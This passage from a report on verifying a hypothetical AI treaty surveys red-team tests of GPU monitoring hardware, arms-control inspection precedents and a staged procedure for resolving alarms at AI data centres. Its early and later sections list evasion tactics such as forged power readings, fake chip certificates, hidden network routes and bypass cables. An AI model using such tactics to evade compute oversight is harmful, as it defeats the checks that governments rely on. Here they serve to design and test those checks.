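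A and B can't know a critic's motives, but they can ask how the proposed evasion works, what it would cost, and what test result would settle the matter. The red team can then try the evasion in the next trial. If no result would satisfy the critic, the critic is objecting to the treaty itself, and further tests won't resolve that objection. Stricter standards usually require more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying and more inclined to restrict what inspectors see.

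Governments can start joint tests long before they agree on a standard. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work on an international system for sharing seismic data. The group ran its first technical test in 1984 and agreed on a second, larger one in 1987. According to a United Nations document, experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, had presented related national research by then or soon after. A third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996), while governments were negotiating the treaty.

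The 1996 treaty's monitoring system used much of the group's work, which shows that scientists from rival states can build shared evidence before their governments reach a deal. But Daley calls the group an imperfect model for AI because it needed two decades and worked within an established system of arms control talks. He recommends short test cycles that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

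### Tests under way in 2026

The first AI trials are small. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers in normal use, each with eight H100 GPUs (the H200's predecessor). The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded.

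The institute's red team writes its own attack plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. The attacks include forged power readings, fake identity certificates for chips, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Before testing starts, the two organisations agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes.

Lucid's success targets include estimating computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%, and detecting GPUs moved without permission. They do not include a false-alarm rate. Even if all 16 GPUs ran for the full 18 months without a false alarm, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would show only that a data centre with 10,000 similar GPUs should have fewer than about 3.4 false alarms a day. Lucid says that the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

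Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot for rerunning declared work. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method of comparing outputs on a rack of H200 GPUs. Amodo also tracks progress across the field. Lucid Computing reports that, in Amodo's assessment, red-teaming of recomputation systems has not started and work on securing the servers that would do the reruns is behind schedule.

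Chip export controls could provide more data without waiting for a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using them to try out methods that later agreements might need, such as auditor-directed video tours of data centres. An exporter's checks could reveal ordinary faults and false alarms, but they would not show how the methods perform against a government determined to cheat.

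None of these projects is a joint trial by rival governments. After a workshop of about 40 people in California, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field was short of money and skilled staff, and that China had almost no researchers working on AI treaty verification. Chinese and Western researchers have since published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. The think tank IFP has proposed that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. For now, experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the official talks to produce, at most, a way for the two sides to notify each other of serious incidents.

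## How arms control treaties have handled suspected violations

A and B could base their procedure for handling alarms on arms control treaties. Since the 1970s, governments have written rules for suspected violations into several such treaties, including deadlines for answering questions, votes on inspections and limits on what inspectors may see. They have used some of these rules in disputes and have never used others.

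### Asking for an explanation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, 193 states have given up chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects these states and answers to an Executive Council of 41 member states.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance should, whenever possible, first ask that state for an explanation. The other state has ten days to provide enough information to settle the doubt and explain how it does so. The doubting state can also ask through the treaty's Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours and allows ten days for a reply. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can demand more information and have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the doubting state can request a special meeting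 of all the members, which can recommend any measures it considers appropriate.

In October 2021, 45 states used the opening step against Russia after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned there with a nerve agent. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the request as the least confrontational option. It contained four questions and treated the poisoning as a possible failure of Russian law enforcement, which gave Russia a way to cooperate without admitting an attack. Two days later Russia replied with a 235-page document and its own questions for Western governments. The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia had not tried to answer the four questions, while the Russian Federation (2021) complained that the Western replies, though on time, were "bereft of substance".

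Both sides met the ten-day deadline, but neither accepted the other's answer. Nobody is assigned to judge at this stage whether an answer is good enough, so a state can reply on time without resolving the doubt.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. It doesn't have to ask for an explanation first, but it must give the information behind its concern. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither of the two states involved can vote.

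An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the timetable for a site that the state has not declared:

- The OPCW names the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
- Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 24 hours, the state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site or proposes a different one that encloses it.
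- Within 36 hours, the state brings the inspectors to the boundary. There they can watch the exits, search departing vehicles (except private cars) and take samples of air and soil.
- If the two sides still disagree about the boundary 72 hours later, the state's version stands.
- Within 108 hours of their arrival, the state lets the inspectors in. They can stay for 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

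A state could therefore have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. That is too short to dismantle a chemical plant unnoticed, with inspectors at the gate for most of that time, but long enough to delete files in a data centre. B could detect the deletion only if it already held commitments to the missing records.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether banned chemicals are present, much as the sealed software in Cankaya's design would report only an agreed answer. It can also let the inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exchange, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for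 example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and go further only as necessary.

Several countries have rehearsed challenge inspections. According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), British officials concluded from trials at their own government sites that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being steered. These were friendly exercises, usually with about ten inspectors, and the hosts had no violation to hide. They therefore provide stronger evidence that managed access protects secrets than that it detects violations.

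After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors report what they found and how much access they got. The Executive Council then decides whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay towards the inspection.

### Inspections under the test-ban treaty

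The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar procedure, but nobody has used it because the treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by nine of the 44 required states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty allows 48 hours for an explanation, rather than ten days (CTBTO, 2023).

A request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or a state's own technical means, such as satellites, so a spy's report alone would not be enough. The accused state has up to 72 hours to respond, and a 51-member Executive Council votes within 96 hours of the request. If at least 30 members vote in favour, inspectors arrive within six days of the request. The deadlines are short because aftershocks die away and xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, has a half-life of about five days.

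The inspectors can search a continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70. They report on their progress within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Drilling, the most intrusive method, needs its own majority vote. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request more inspections.

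Abstentions help a chemical weapons inspection go ahead but help block a test-ban inspection. Stopping a chemical inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of council members, so the inspection would go ahead even if 60% voted to stop it and the rest abstained. A test-ban inspection would fail if 22 of the 51 members abstained, even if nobody opposed it. An accused state with many trading partners would much prefer the test-ban rule, because those partners could help it by abstaining.

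### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

IAEA inspectors can follow up their own doubts, such as a discrepancy in a plant's material accounts, without one state accusing another. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, they can visit places outside their routine inspections, which is called complementary access. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for certain visits to declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. These visits are selective because the protocol bars the agency from checking a state's extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically" (quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*). The agency must let the state respond to its questions and must arrange managed access if the state asks, according to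 NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021).

If the agency still can't do its job with the information it has, it can request a special inspection under the state's main safeguards agreement. The two sides must consult at once, but the inspectors need the state's consent to enter, and the agreement sets no deadline. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent and order the state to comply. The Board can then find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

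A state that objects to an inspection can delay it well beyond a 24-hour deadline. In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for access to two undeclared locations, and Iran refused until August. The inspectors then found particles of processed uranium, and the dispute shifted to where they came from. In November 2022 the IAEA's Board decided it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the particles at these locations and a third, according to IAEA (2023). In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, more than five years after the first request for access.

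The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers had a procedure meant to prevent such delays. If Iran's explanation of a suspicious site did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. The two had 14 days to agree. After that, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days. Five votes were enough to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

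Critics objected that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. Supporters, including the US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, replied that traces of uranium would survive. Later inspections support Moniz: the IAEA found uranium particles at one of the locations it reached in 2020, even though Iran had demolished most of the buildings there in about 2004. But weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as computer modelling, might leave nothing to find, and an AI training run is more like that kind of work.

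Nobody appears to have used the 24-day procedure before the deal broke down. The United States left in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol. According to IAEA (2021), Iran's decision "seriously undermined" monitoring.

### Consultative commissions between two rivals

A treaty between only A and B might look more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had no outside inspection agency. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission for their 1972 treaties. Their delegations met there in private, usually twice a year, and either side could raise a suspected violation. The commission took no votes and had no inspectors. Each side's evidence came from its own satellites and from whatever the other side chose to tell it.

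This could work for ordinary misunderstandings. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviet delegation said they were launch-control centres. American analysts kept watching, and by 1977 they had seen enough to accept the explanation and close the matter.

Later treaties added inspections. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Disputes still went to a commission of the two governments. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the commission could not settle the question, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

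The commission for the 2010 New START treaty was just as dependent on goodwill. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of refusing inspections and a commission meeting, and the next month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

The procedures differ most in how easily someone can stop them:

| Procedure | What starts it | Delay | Access | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
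| **Chemical challenge inspection** | A request from any member | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours | Managed access to one site for 84 hours | Three-quarters of the Council |
| **Test-ban on-site inspection** | A request based on technical data | Up to 6 days | Up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days | 22 of 51 Council members, even by abstaining |
| **IAEA complementary access** | The agency's own questions | Usually 24 hours, sometimes 2 | Managed access to selected places | The state, by refusing |
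| **IAEA special inspection** | The agency finds its information inadequate | No fixed limit | Extra places and records, by agreement | The state, by refusing |
| **2015 Iran deal** | IAEA doubts about an undeclared site | Up to 24 days after the request | Access or an agreed substitute | Four of eight participants |
| **US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions** | A question from either side | Until the commission answers, if ever | Mainly what the other side volunteers | Either side |

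The last column covers only the formal rules. In practice, a state can always keep inspectors out of a site it controls, and a treaty can at most attach a consequence to the refusal.

### Two suspicions that proved wrong

Five disputes show how well such procedures, or improvised substitutes, worked in practice. They are famous because they mattered or went badly, so A and B can't use them to estimate how often suspicions are mistaken or how often a procedure fails.

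On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American satellites had detected activity at the site at about the same time, and some US officials suspected a secret test. Russia, which had signed the test-ban treaty the year before, said the tremor was an earthquake.

No inspectors visited the site, but seismologists compared records from more stations and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a weaker tremor at the same place a few hours later, which is common after earthquakes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence and announced in November that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site.

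An inspection might not have settled the suspicion. A team sent to the test site to search a circle of 1,000 square kilometres, which has a radius of about 18 kilometres, would have been searching more than 100 kilometres from the source. It would have found no trace of an explosion, and sceptics could have said that Russia had hidden it well.

In the second case, American intelligence saw North Korea digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, and some analysts thought it would hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. After the press reported the suspicion in August 1998, North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999, alongside large American shipments of food aid, which Washington said were not a payment.

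An American team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the tunnels' size and layout, and the team judged the tunnels unsuitable for either kind of plant. The State Department said it could not rule out some other nuclear purpose, but a second visit in 2000 found no sign of one.

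The visits found no violation in the tunnels, but they did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002 the United States accused the country of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at its main nuclear complex.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required radars that gave early warning of missile attack to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

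The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two delegations disagreed about its purpose and had no third party to decide between them. The Soviet side made its own accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress and their staff walk through the half-built station. The visitors saw poor construction and many empty rooms, but they could not establish the radar's purpose from what they saw.

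In October 1989, six years after the photograph, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar violated the treaty. By then the Soviet leadership and its relations with Washington had changed, though the evidence was much the same.

The treaty's drafters tried to avoid arguments about purpose by regulating where radars stood and which way they faced, both of which a satellite can see. But the treaty made an exception for radars used for space tracking, so the parties could still argue about what a radar was for. An AI treaty could have the same problem with an exemption such as one for medical research, because A could describe a forbidden training run as medical and B would have to show that it wasn't.

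### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material in May 1992. It reported that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and the mix of isotopes in them indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times over a number of years. The United States also supplied satellite pictures of two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. The agency could therefore compare North Korea's report, its inspectors' measurements and outside intelligence. Krawec credits this kind of cross-checking with making the IAEA system work.

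Waste from two suspected nuclear waste stores could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused, calling them military sites. The agency's Board saw satellite pictures of the sites and gave North Korea a month to comply. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

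The procedure produced a finding in less than two months. The agency did not have to prove how much plutonium was missing, because North Korea's refusal to let it find out was enough. But the finding did not get inspectors into the waste stores. In the 1994 deal that froze the plutonium programme, the United States accepted that inspectors could wait years for access. The deal collapsed before they got it, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

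### Iraq before 2003

Inspectors in Iraq had far better access. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. Over the next four months, the UN's inspectors for chemical, biological and missile programmes carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some undeclared items, including missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

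American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. Their own investigators searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. They found old chemical shells but no militarily significant stocks.

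In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping full records, and for years it lied about what it had owned. Inspectors therefore could never account for all of its weapons, and many governments wrongly assumed that Iraq had hidden the missing ones. Supervised destruction, or a trustworthy record of the destruction, would have removed much of that doubt.

The intelligence was also weaker than it looked. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Multiple reports that trace back to the same person don't corroborate each other. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Under that standard, they could interpret an inspection that found nothing only as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well.

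### Which doubts could evidence settle?

The amount of access inspectors had does not explain how these disputes ended. The doubt about Novaya Zemlya ended after 11 weeks, although no inspector went there. In Iraq, inspectors went almost everywhere, but the government with the strongest suspicions still went to war.

How specific the suspicion was mattered more. American officials suspected an explosion at a particular place and time in 1997 and a reactor in a particular tunnel in 1998, and in both cases a measurement or a visit could prove them wrong. But finding empty buildings, however many, could not disprove the suspicion that Iraq had weapons somewhere. B would therefore do better to ask A what happened in one hall on one night than to ask whether A is generally honest, and to say beforehand which answer would satisfy it.

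Neither of the two real violators had a strong reason to resolve the suspicions. The Soviet Union could keep repeating its explanation without serious consequences, and North Korea could tolerate a finding against it and keep its waste stores closed. The accuser had sound evidence early on in both disputes, but the Soviet dispute lacked a neutral body to reach a finding, and the North Korean dispute lacked a consequence that North Korea feared more than disclosure.

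### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

Chemical challenge inspections are fast, neutral and hard to block, so they seem to solve several of these problems. Yet no state had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request seems to have followed. States have made many accusations in that time. Tucker notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection there.

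He expected any government considering a request to take into account politics, the need to protect its intelligence sources, and the risk that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The accuser has to explain its concern, which may reveal how it knows. B would reveal less if the alarm came from instruments that A had already agreed to.

An inspection might also find nothing. Meier and Kelle raise this doubt about inspecting Russia over the Navalny poisoning, although much was already known about the suspected Russian programme. Making a small amount of nerve agent doesn't require a large factory, and a team with 84 hours could easily miss the evidence. The guilty state could then cite the inspection report as evidence that it had complied.

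Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. The voting rule weakens this argument, because a patron would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. But a patron could still make the inspection pointless by protecting the violator afterwards. In 2017, for example, Russia used its Security Council veto to end a UN-OPCW investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria.

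The OPCW points out that states have asked for missions other than challenge inspections. Over the past decade it has sent teams to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom under improvised arrangements. These missions are less confrontational, and the host often invites them, but they can do less. The fact-finding mission in Syria, for instance, had no mandate to name those responsible for an attack (International Peace Institute, 2017). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), prompted by the April 2018 chemical attack on the town of Douma, considers a challenge inspection, but no government requested one.

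Syria also shows how long doubt can last under the gentler approach. The OPCW spent years questioning the Assad government's declaration of its chemical weapons. Inspectors began to learn how much it had left out only after that government fell in December 2024. More than 100 locations may have had some part in the programme, according to OPCW (2026), and inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026), a group that documents abuses in the war, the new authorities amended the declaration in June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and storage sites, and 19 of the OPCW's 26 open questions were still unresolved at the end of that month. A challenge inspection might have exposed some of this earlier, but the accuser would have had to name the right site.

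A more optimistic explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations without anyone having to carry out an inspection. This may be true of some states, but a state deterred by the threat looks the same as one that never meant to cheat. Tucker reports the opposite worry, that the right to inspect will lose its power to deter if nobody uses it.

Practical gaps would slow an inspection, though they probably don't explain why no state has requested one. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not provided details of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. States might have fixed these gaps long ago if they had expected an inspection. Several explanations could be true at once, and with no request to study, nobody can say how much each contributes.

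One obstacle is that the OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation", as its head reminded member states (OPCW, 2025), so a government always has to make the accusation. Treaties often assign challenge inspections to neutral bodies. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 agreements and found that they assign 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge verification to institutions rather than rival states, though these are provisions on paper, not inspections that took place. Giving the job to a neutral body does not help if no government is willing to request an inspection.

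For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. States would then avoid the political consequences of accusing a rival, but no government official could decide to let a weak alarm go. With one false alarm a day, as in the earlier example, inspectors would be at A's data centres every day, and A would soon stop letting them in. An automatic trigger is easier to defend if it starts with a small step, such as a request for one job's records, and leads to a visit only if the records don't settle the doubt.

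## A step-by-step disclosure procedure for AI data centres

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for resolving an alarm at an AI data centre, but several proposals contain parts of one. Baker and colleagues list ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown. Cankaya wants the investigation to end in a verdict of technical error or malice, but does not describe what the investigation should involve, which he calls a partly political question. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set some deadlines in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

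The table combines these parts into seven steps. The automatic recheck builds on Cankaya's design, the site inspection comes from Scher and colleagues, and the other steps come from Baker and colleagues. The exact order of the steps, the conditions for starting each one and closing the case, and the deadlines marked "invented" are illustrative.

| Step | What starts it | Who learns what | Deadline | What closes the case |
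|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic recheck** | Any mismatch | Both sides learn whether the mismatch recurs | 1 day (invented) | New reruns match the record |
| **Request for explanation** | The mismatch recurs | B reads A's written answer | 5 days (Scher and colleagues) | A names a known fault and supplies the agreed proof |
| **Larger sample of records** | A's proof is missing or incomplete | B learns how many more records match | 3 days (invented) | The results fit A's explanation |
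| **Fuller test output** | Some results don't fit | B learns where the outputs differ, and by how much | 2 days (invented) | The differences identify a fault |
| **Examination by cleared staff** | The cause is still unclear | A's engineers, then a joint panel, read the records and answer set questions | 5 days (invented) | The panel agrees on an innocent cause |
| **Inspection on site** | The panel can't agree | Inspectors see the machines | Access in 24 hours (Scher and colleagues), then 7 days (invented) | Inspectors confirm a fault |
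| **Reading of code** | Inspectors can't confirm a fault | B's specialists read the code behind the job | 7 days (invented) | The code does only permitted work and reproduces the recorded output |

If every step takes as long as the table allows, the procedure lasts 31 days.

### Following one mismatch through the steps

Suppose the mismatch concerns the job that A ran in its 20,000-chip data centre on 14 March and declared as inference for a customer. B draws the job's record on 17 March. The record matches its fingerprint, but rerunning the job gives a different output. Cankaya treats this as grounds for investigation, since A may have misreported the job or its settings, or the equipment may have failed. If A couldn't produce the record, or produced one that didn't match its fingerprint, Cankaya would count that as failing the check outright.

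The automatic recheck happens inside the sealed environment. In Cankaya's design, this contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. They should have different components and software, so that they are unlikely to share a fault. Each cluster reruns the job. (If the clusters disagree with each other, the environment releases no result, and the two sides have to investigate the clusters.)

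If a stray particle disturbed B's first rerun, the new reruns will match A's record and the case closes. But if the particle disturbed the original job on 14 March, the record is wrong, and the reruns will agree with each other but never with the record. A recheck can therefore resolve a false alarm caused by a fault in the checking equipment, but not one caused by a fault in A's data centre.

Such errors should be rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one finding up to roughly one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to roughly 30. At the higher rate, 20,000 devices would have about five errors a year. If B samples one job in 1,000, it would select an affected job about once in 190 years. An AI chip contains many memory devices, so the true interval could be much shorter, but A could hardly blame stray particles several times a year.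 A could refuse the recheck only by withholding the record, and it would then fail the check.

The mismatch recurs, so on 18 March B asks A for an explanation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. They chose half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because AI advances quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

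A replies that technicians updated the software in one hall at noon on 14 March and forgot to log it. This answer is useful because B can test it. Jobs that ran in that hall after noon should match when the clusters use the new software, and earlier jobs should match when they use the old version. An answer such as "a temporary malfunction" would give B nothing to test. If A doesn't answer, B can move straight to the larger sample.

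B now draws 1,000 more records from the same hall and week, which Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation. B could also assign more analysts to the hall or run new tests on its records. If the hall ran a million jobs that week and A falsified 5,000 of the records, as in the earlier sampling example, B has a 99.3% chance of drawing at least one falsified record. The extra checking also takes up A's time and money, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives A a reason to keep good logs. A has already agreed to keep these records, so refusing to produce them would count as failing each check.

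Suppose 995 of the records match under one version of the software or the other, as A predicted, but five match under neither. A did update its software, but it may have used the update to hide something else. B therefore asks for fuller test output on these five records and the original one. The sealed software normally reports little more than which records failed. For these six, it also reports which chips ran each job, where the outputs first differ and how large the differences are. The differences are far too large to be rounding errors, and all six jobs ran on the same group of 64 chips. The group may have a hardware fault, or it may have been running something A hadn't declared. If A objects to releasing a particular detail, it could propose another way to answer the same question. If it refuses altogether, the case goes directly to an inspection.

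In the next step, people examine the records. Baker and colleagues would start with A's most relevant employees, who may already have access to the records through a whistleblower programme, and involve more people if necessary. A's engineers read the six records inside the sealed environment and answer set questions, such as which program produced each output. They may recognise a cause that nobody programmed the checking software to look for. Because they work for the suspect, a panel from both countries repeats the examination if their answers don't settle the case. The panel makes a cover-up harder even if it can't compel anyone to tell the truth, because each additional engineer who has to lie might instead report the violation. If A keeps its staff away from the panel, it breaches the procedure, and B can request an inspection.

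*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. The job of 14 March is over, but inspectors can still find the 64 chips, compare their serial numbers with A's declaration and give them test jobs with known answers. They can also look for cables that bypass the network taps. A chip that still makes mistakes would support A's account, so A should keep failed parts until the case closes.

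*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such physical inspections as feasible now, though they need a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. But the most demanding AI audits, which include destructive hardware tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception, are beyond current technology and organisations, according to a study the paper cites. Inspectors could therefore count A's chips today, but might not expose a carefully prepared deception.

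In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspected state and the accusing state both approve the inspectors. While the inspectors wait for access, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. An inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. However, if the treaty's technical body decides that its checks can't provide enough assurance about a set of chips, their owner must switch them off. A could therefore keep the inspectors out, but might lose the use of the chips.

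If the inspection finds no fault, B's specialists read the code that A says produced the six outputs. They run it to check whether it reproduces the recorded outputs, and look for any part that updates a model's weights, which would mean that A was training. Baker and colleagues point out that letting B read A's code breaks the confidentiality that the rest of the system protects. But Scher and Thiergart note that temporary access would give B correctly labelled examples of A's real work, which could make B's monitors more accurate. A may have an honest reason to refuse, since its code is valuable, so the treaty could let A propose readers from a neutral country. If B rejects every alternative, the case remains unresolved.

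B does not always have to follow the steps in order. If 1,000 chips raise alarms at once, it would make sense to request an inspection immediately. B can also save three days by drawing the larger sample while A is writing its explanation. B should not share the results until A has answered, because A could adjust its explanation to fit them.

### How the procedure ends

Deadlines ensure that the investigation ends, but it may end without finding the cause, since a stray particle may leave no trace. If the procedure allowed only the two verdicts in Cankaya's requirement, the parties would have to choose one as the default for unexplained cases, and they would either condemn an honest A or excuse a dishonest one.

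The parties could instead allow a third result, "unexplained", and use the joint trial to agree on how many such cases a year are normal. An honest A should stay within that limit most years, while a dishonest A that relied on unexplained faults to cover violations would soon exceed it. The limit would have to be low, because A could hide a few violations within it. Allowing a third result departs from Cankaya's requirement but describes the evidence more accurately.

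### What several tests do to the error rates

In the earlier base-rate example, B's 10,000 checks a year covered five violations and produced 4.5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones on average. Suppose the automatic recheck confirms 95% of real violations and 2% of false alarms, and the larger sample confirms 95% and 1% of the cases that reach it. If the errors are independent, the procedure gives these results:

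| | Real violations left | False alarms left | Share of cases that are real | Share of all violations still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First alarm** | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% | 90% |
| **After the recheck** | 4.3 | 2 | 68% | 86% |
| **After the larger sample** | 4.1 | 0.02 | 99.5% | 81% |

At the end, nearly every remaining case is a real violation, and B would pursue an innocent case this far only about once in 50 years. But B now misses almost one of the five violations on average, up from half of one. B might miss fewer in practice, because a violation clumsy enough to raise the first alarm may also be easier to confirm.

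Adding steps would cause B to miss more violations. If B wrongly cleared 5% of the remaining violations at each of the seven steps, overall detection would fall to 63%. B should therefore close a case only when it has positive evidence of an innocent cause. Otherwise, a violator could escape by passing any one of the tests.

B could also make up for the loss by lowering the first alarm threshold. To get overall detection back to 90%, the first test would have to catch 99.7% of violations. If its scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example, false alarms would rise from 100 to about 2,000. The recheck would reduce them to 40, and the larger sample to 0.4. A would then have to answer about 40 mistaken requests for explanation a year instead of two. Lowering the threshold is therefore attractive only if the recheck is cheap and the requests don't damage relations.

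Correlated errors would do more harm. Suppose ten of the 100 false alarms come from software updates that A's staff failed to log and have since forgotten. The recheck and the larger sample would both use the wrong software again, so neither step would clear any of the ten. B would be left with about 14 cases, of which only 4.1 are real. The share of real cases would be 29%, rather than 99.5%.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal this problem. If testers ran the recheck on all 9,995 honest workloads, the ten forgotten updates would raise its false-positive rate only from 2% to 2.1%. But those ten make up a tenth of the false alarms that reach the recheck. The parties therefore need to test each later step on jobs that have already raised a false alarm. To be 95% confident that the recheck wrongly confirms no more than 2% of them, they would need to test about 150 such jobs without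 an error. From the 40 false alarms in the invented trial described earlier, they could conclude only that the rate was below about 7%.

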